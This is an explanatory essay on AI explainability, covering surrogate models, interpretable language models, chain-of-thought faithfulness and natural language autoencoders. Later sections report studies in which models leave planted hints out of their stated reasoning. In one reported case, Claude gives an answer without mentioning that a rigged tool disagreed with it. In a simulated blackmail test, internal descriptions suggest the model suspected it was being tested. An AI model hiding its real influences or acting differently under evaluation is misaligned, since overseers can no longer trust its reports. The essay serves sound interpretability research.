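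The loan network shows how the method can mislead. Our applicant has only eight possible altered files, counting the original, so we can use them all instead of a sample. The postcode correctly gets a weight of zero. The other results depend on how quickly π<sub>x</sub> falls with each changed entry:

| Applicant has | Network's score | LIME, no fall | LIME, halved per change | LIME, cut to a tenth per change |
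|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both income and savings | 1 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| One of them | 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| *Weight on each of income and savings* | | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Weights of 0.50 and 0.50, like the equal weights inside the network, do not show that income or savings alone would have been enough. With the fastest fall, both weights are close to zero, because removing one entry changes nothing and files missing both hardly count. The applicant might then conclude that neither income nor savings mattered.

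More data would not help, because no weighted sum fits this network. To match it, the sum would have to give 0 for neither and 1 for either alone, but then it would give 2 for both. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. In the first version above, the surrogate accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the score, which should make a careful reader suspicious.

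### Whether a surrogate has to be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that every surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, we could use it instead. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so Rudin concludes that people can't trust its explanations.

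This is a good argument against surrogates that cover everything a network does, but it doesn't apply to true statements about part of what it does. For example, "The network approves everyone with a high income" has no exceptions, but it can't replace the network because it leaves out everyone else. We can also check whether a surrogate agrees with the network on the output we want to explain.

Agreement between a surrogate and the original model isn't enough, because the surrogate can reach the same answer from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's results, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with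 race.

A similar surrogate for the loan network is the rule "approve anyone who has savings or lives in a prosperous district". It agrees with the network on 95% of applicants and disagrees with it only on people without savings whose income and postcode don't match. But it would lead our applicant to think the postcode counted. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which would be a fair description of this one.

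### Surrogates as idealisations

Critics say that surrogates only rationalise a network's outputs, because surrogates work differently from the network and sometimes give different answers. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the "rationalization objection" and replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their subjects, yet scientists gain real understanding from them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that scientific explanations have never had to be strictly true, but wants to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

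The comparison with science helps only if the false parts are harmless. The weighted sum for the loan network misstates how income and savings combine, which is what our applicant needs to know, but it is still a good answer for someone who asks only whether the postcode counted. The surrogate that uses postcodes would give that person the wrong answer.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes a standard of "bounded factivity", or truth within limits that the explanation states. In the loan example, "the score is within 0.25 of 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B" is true of every file. It puts our applicant's score between 1 and 1.5, which implies the approval, so a surrogate with an error limit can give a true explanation of the kind Hempel wanted. But for an applicant with only a high income, it puts the score between 0.5 and 1. The bank refuses anyone who scores exactly 0.5, so we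 still can't tell whether a high income alone would have been enough.

Oh also points out that we trust human experts whose stated reasons often don't match what they were paying attention to. But we trust them because their judgments are usually right, which may be a reason to rely on a network's answers but not to believe a surrogate's account of them. Oh limits the defence to models that help scientists make discoveries. If a surrogate suggests a hypothesis about a disease, experiments can confirm it even if the surrogate was wrong about the network. This doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular output.

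Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends using simplified explanations to judge whether a decision was justified. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can predict a chess computer's moves much more easily by treating it as a player who wants to win than by studying its physics. Zerilli argues that an account in terms of beliefs and desires is often sufficient if it tracks what the system does. Whether it does depends on how we test it. The surrogate that uses postcodes matches 95% of decisions about real applicants, but if we vary the entries freely, it is right about only six of the eight possible files. An account meant to justify a decision should pass this stricter test, or people will argue about a reason that played no part in the decision.

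### Hard to understand, or not explained at all

Erasmus and colleagues think that networks' outputs already have explanations, and that the remaining problem is understanding, which depends partly on the person. On their view, we need an explanation of something to understand it, but we can have one and still not understand. If an explanation is too difficult, we need what they call an interpretation, which turns it into another explanation that is easier to understand.

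Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number. If we care only about positive inputs, we can replace this rule with "it returns the number it receives". The new explanation covers fewer cases, but it is exactly true of them. "Anyone with income or savings scores 1" is an equally exact interpretation of the loan network's formula. They also count approximations such as LIME as interpretations.

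Páez objects to counting approximations as interpretations. Erasmus and colleagues require explanations to be true, so by their own standard a false surrogate isn't an explanation, and going from an explanation to a surrogate doesn't produce another explanation. This is a fair criticism of a list of LIME weights presented on its own, but it doesn't apply to exact interpretations or to approximations that come with a true statement of their error.

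Páez would rather stop using the word "explanation" for these methods and ask whether people understand the system, which they show by what they can do with it, such as predicting its outputs, repairing it or gaming it. Surrogates need only be "true enough", in Elgin's phrase. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also define understanding in terms of human abilities. One advantage of this approach is that researchers can measure abilities, as they do in user studies.

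Páez prefers surrogates for the whole model to methods that explain one output at a time, and uses another of de Regt's examples to support this. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why, because understanding why takes a climate model that includes the greenhouse effect. Similarly, someone may know which feature changed an output without knowing how the features work together. A small decision tree could show how they do, and the person could follow its other branches to see what would have happened in other cases.

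But an account can be good enough for one task and useless for another. A loan broker could use the surrogate with postcodes to predict 95% of the bank's decisions, but a refused applicant who relied on it and moved to a prosperous district would be refused again. Páez partly adopts Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski's view of understanding, which requires people to draw correct conclusions about what would have happened if things had been different. Páez thinks truth is too strict a requirement here, because many such claims are impossible to verify. However, one forward pass is usually enough to verify a claim about how a change to a network's input would have changed its output, so there is little reason to accept one that is only "true enough".

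### One pattern for many outputs

Philip Kitcher argued, most fully in a 1989 essay, that we explain things by unifying them. A good explanation belongs to a system that derives as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Newton's laws explain the fall of an apple partly because we can derive the orbits of the planets by the same pattern of argument.

Prasetya argued in a 2022 reply to Erasmus and colleagues that complexity makes a phenomenon less explainable on this account, and that their indefeasibility thesis therefore fails. Erasmus and Brunet answered that neural networks have unifying explanations too. Páez notes that their answer depends on their earlier claim that we can deduce a network's outputs from laws.

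The loan network is easy to unify, because one short rule covers every decision. A large network also has a single pattern for all its outputs, since every forward pass uses the same formula. But Kitcher also wanted patterns to be strict, so that they can't fit anything at all. The formula fits almost any set of outputs if we leave the parameters open, and if we fill them in, we have to accept billions of separate numbers without explanation. Prasetya therefore seems right that complexity counts against the explanation, although a large network may have a simpler pattern that nobody has found.

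### Models built to be read

Rudin's solution is to stop using opaque models for important decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Researchers gained much more from being able to interpret the results, which helped them find mistakes in their data. The imaginary bank could likewise replace its network with the rule "approve anyone with income or savings". The model would then be its own explanation, so the explanation could not be inaccurate.

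Fleisher notes that many developers see a large advantage in neural networks for tasks such as translation and recognising images. Nobody has a short list of rules that can hold a conversation, so a readable language model has to be a compromise. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe one called Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Before training it, they used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model calculates its token scores, it expresses its internal state in terms of these concepts and three times as many unlabelled ones that it learns for itself. The score of a token y is then

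$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where φ<sub>c</sub>(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a residual that no concept covers. In our example, the third token's score of 0 might consist of 1.5 from a concept for rivers, −1.2 from a concept for cookery and −0.3 from the residual. Unlike a surrogate, this sum is part of the model's own calculation.

The model is also trained to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its importance gives it a kind of input that appeared in its training.

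Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer hurts performance by training pairs of smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with about 58% for six older open models of similar size. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with about 45% for five such models. The other models had used two to sixteen times as much computation as Steerling-8B, so we can't tell how much of either gap is due to the concept layer.

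The explanations also have limits. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because the model performed much worse without it. In the final version, concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions, but that includes concepts with no label. The labels can also be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sum would still be correct, but someone reading the label would misunderstand why the token got its score. An AI judge compared labelled concepts with the tokens whose scores they raise most, and gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5.

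Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. Most of its computation happens before the concept layer, in layers much like those of other language models. The sum can show that a concept for rivers raised the third token's score, but researchers still have to trace the earlier layers to find out how the prompt activated that concept.

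## Explanations that models give in words: from 2022

Steerling-8B's explanations are short labels, but anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in full sentences. From 2022, researchers also used a technique called chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because it made the answers more accurate. Both kinds of text resemble a person's explanation of something they did.

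### Reasons that were also causes

We usually explain what people do by giving their reasons. For example, Ann opened a savings account because she wanted a loan and believed that the bank favoured savers. Many philosophers in the 1950s thought that an explanation like this makes an act intelligible without naming a cause. Donald Davidson disagreed in the 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Ann might have had that wish and belief but opened the account only because a friend at the bank asked her to. Her wish for a loan would then justify what she did but not explain it. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an act only if it was also a cause of it.

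People are often wrong about what caused their own choices. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments, so they infer a plausible cause from general beliefs about how people decide. Outsiders asked to guess the causes gave much the same answers.

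*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) mentions a 1978 objection that this evidence compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups. A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues largely avoids the objection. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

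By Davidson's standard, a model's stated reason explains its answer only if what it cites helped produce that answer. We can apply this standard without deciding whether models have beliefs or wishes, because the stated reason is often a fact in the prompt, such as a patient's age, and we can test whether that fact had an effect. Suppose the imaginary bank has a chatbot write its letters, and the chatbot tells our applicant, "We approved your loan because you live in a prosperous district." This explanation is false because the network ignores postcodes, though someone who knew only the approval rates might well guess it.

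Unlike a human report, a chain of thought can be a cause of the answer it explains, because the model computes the answer from the words of the chain as well as from the prompt. The resampling studies described earlier confirmed this. A reason the model writes after the answer can only report what caused that answer.

### Planted hints

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to ask it a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, researchers conclude that the hint caused the switch and check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

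Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In some prompts, they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, and in others they suggested an answer. Both changes swayed the models, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

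Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they mentioned a hint that influenced their answer 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model. The rates also depend on what counts as a mention. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

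It also matters whether we read a model's reasoning or only its final answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A user who saw only the answer would therefore have found no such words in about two-thirds of cases. These figures come from a keyword search, and a chain of thought can contain a keyword without presenting the hint as a reason.

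### What an omission shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought may be incomplete rather than false when it leaves out a hint. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains did not mention the hint. Replacing these chains with three dots changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had often affected the answer. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through a chain that never mentions it. For example, a professor's suggestion of B might lead a model to write arguments for B, which might then lead it to answer B.

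Such arguments are real causes of the answer, so by Lewis's standard they help to explain it. But they explain poorly why the model chose B rather than the option it would have chosen without the hint. Similarly, a bribed judge may write a careful opinion and follow it in setting the sentence, but the opinion leaves out the bribe, which is what a reader most needs to know about.

Zaman and Srivastava suspect that many chains of thought omit the hint only because a short text can't include everything. They sampled each question many times and estimated how often at least one chain in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimate reached about 90% for one model in batches of 16. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and it barely rose for hints given as metadata or black squares.

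This is weak support for their explanation. Even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 89% of batches of 16 would contain a mention, but most users read only one chain. Chen and colleagues also found that chains that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hint was left out for lack of space.

### Predicting a model from its own account

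Hint tests look for failures. We can also ask how much people learn from a model's explanations when nobody has planted anything. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation of one answer helps an observer to predict the model's answer to a similar question. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

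$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For the loan network, take the six files that differ from our approved applicant's in one or two entries. The network approves five of them, so an observer who always predicts approval is right about five. The explanation "income or savings is enough" lets the observer predict all six correctly, a gain of 1. The explanation "we approve people in prosperous districts and nobody else" would lead to only two correct predictions, a gain of −3.

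Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two facts. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. The explanations helped the observers for every model tested, with gains from 11% to 37%. Even perfect explanations couldn't have produced a gain of 100%, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. For one model with a gain of 36%, the highest possible gain was 78%.

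An explanation might help just because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack, but explanations from unrelated models still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of their own choices were much like outsiders' guesses.

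Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results are compatible with those of the hint tests. Any sensible explanation would mention most of the facts in the prediction tests, such as a patient's cholesterol, while a planted hint is a bad reason for an answer. The prediction tests don't clearly support the natural inference that models leave out influences that would look bad. When the task was to guess people's incomes, explanations misled observers more often after a change in education or occupation than after a change in race or sex.

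### Training a model to name what it relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tried to train models to report such influences. They gave a model a question along with a suggested answer, and told it to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on. Then they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had adopted the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential when the model gave that answer at most once in the reruns, and as not influential when it gave it at least three times.

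An accurate report names the suggestion only when it was influential. Zhou and colleagues averaged how often a model named influential suggestions and how often it left out the others, so a model that always or never named the suggestion would score 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

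Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own replies, after correcting the last line of each reply to match the reruns. Four open models reached scores of 0.85 to 0.90, including one that had started at 0.49. When the researchers instead trained that model to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final line still scored 0.50.

The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of information. When a model was trained only on users' suggestions, its score for reporting the influence of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

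The definition of influence has the same weakness as the "but for" test. Suppose a model trained this way decided loans by the bank's rule and received income and savings as separate pieces of information. Neither would count as influential for our applicant, so the correct last line would be "none", even though the approval depended on the two together.

### Where an accurate report comes from

Zhou and colleagues point out that their results concern accuracy, not introspection. A model might report correctly by learning which kinds of question it tends to get right without help. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau therefore distinguish between accurate reports and reports that arise from the process they describe.

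Atkinson and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had randomly chosen weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights from the model's choices, and separately asked the model to state them.

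After 1,000 steps of training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the secret weights, but only 0.25 with its reports. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model could now describe preferences that it had learned only from examples of choices. Because the preferences were random, it could not have inferred them from common sense.

To find out what had changed, the researchers built 32 pairs of models from the early and late versions, training both members of each pair on the same new character. They estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, the same layer contributed most to both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, the layer that contributed most to choosing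 came 11 layers after the one that contributed most to reporting.

This is good evidence that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't yet use the method to decide whether to trust a particular model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but doesn't draw on those preferences.

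If a confabulated account correctly names a reason that caused the choice, it would still explain the choice by Davidson's standard. But the source of a report matters because if a report comes from the process it describes, we have more reason to expect it to stay accurate when that process changes.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can also try to put a model's internal state into words without relying on what the model says about itself. The tool that helped to trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data does this. It is called a natural language autoencoder, and Anthropic published it in May 2026. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

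- The verbaliser receives an activation, the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text, in place of a word. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction AR(z) from the description z:

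$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained, so always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

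The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

The loan network illustrates the score. Its hidden units have the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), depending on whether the applicant has neither, one or both of income and savings. Given a description of only whether the applicant has at least one of them, the best possible reconstructor explains 52% of the variance. Given a description of how many the applicant has, it can recover both values exactly and explain 100%.

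### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can test the autoencoder's descriptions by editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which researchers had used earlier to study planning in a smaller Claude model. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They scaled the difference between the two reconstructions and added it to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the poem changed as intended, with "mouse" or "house" as the most common new endings. In one case, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

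The edit might have worked only because it made the word "mouse" more likely in general. A second experiment reduces this concern. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit named no number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

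The descriptions also contain false details. One description for the rhyming prompt quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that is not in the prompt. False claims about the text remained common throughout training, although claims about its general theme were more reliable than specific ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and checking the findings by other methods.

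*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) helps explain why training doesn't remove the errors. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions of another model's activations. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them, so training would do little to correct errors in the rest. The true share is probably higher than 2%, because a control test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain.

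Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to judge between competing descriptions. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test treated the autoencoder's own descriptions as correct, but some of them may have contained errors.

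### Describing a state without explaining it

Even an accurate description may not explain the output. Šekrst and Geld argue that identifying an activation is separate from stating what it does, and that the reconstruction score measures only how well a description does the first. In the loan network, a reconstructor can recover the values (2, 1) from "this applicant has both income and savings". It could still recover them if the description added "and the second unit is removing the surplus", which is true, or "and the second unit is checking the postcode", which is false, so all three versions would get a perfect score.

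The descriptions are therefore best read as reports of a state. In Woodward's terms, they give the actual value of a cause, but not the rule that connects it to the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept a similar limit. They write that the method reads out what an activation encodes at one point and can't reveal the algorithm the model uses.

The rhyme experiment shows a small part of the rule, which is that changing the state at the line break can change the last word. It also supports treating the planned rhyme as a reason in Davidson's sense, since the plan seems to have been a cause. The experiment doesn't show how the model got from the plan to a whole line ending in the right word.

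Another method can sometimes add to what these descriptions show. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and gone back to it. An attribution graph then gave evidence of how the model's internal state had led to the output, showing that features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92" when the model wrote its answer.

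Šekrst and Geld warn that such checks are hardest where people most want to use the tool. In a simulated test of whether Claude would use blackmail, one description was "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning contained no such suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions became less common when they made test prompts more realistic. This shows that the descriptions reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use, but that difference might be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

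Researchers could still test whether that state affects the model's behavior by weakening it and counting how often the model then chooses blackmail. If the rate rose, the state would help explain why the model had refrained, even if nobody could show that "suspicion" was the right word for it.
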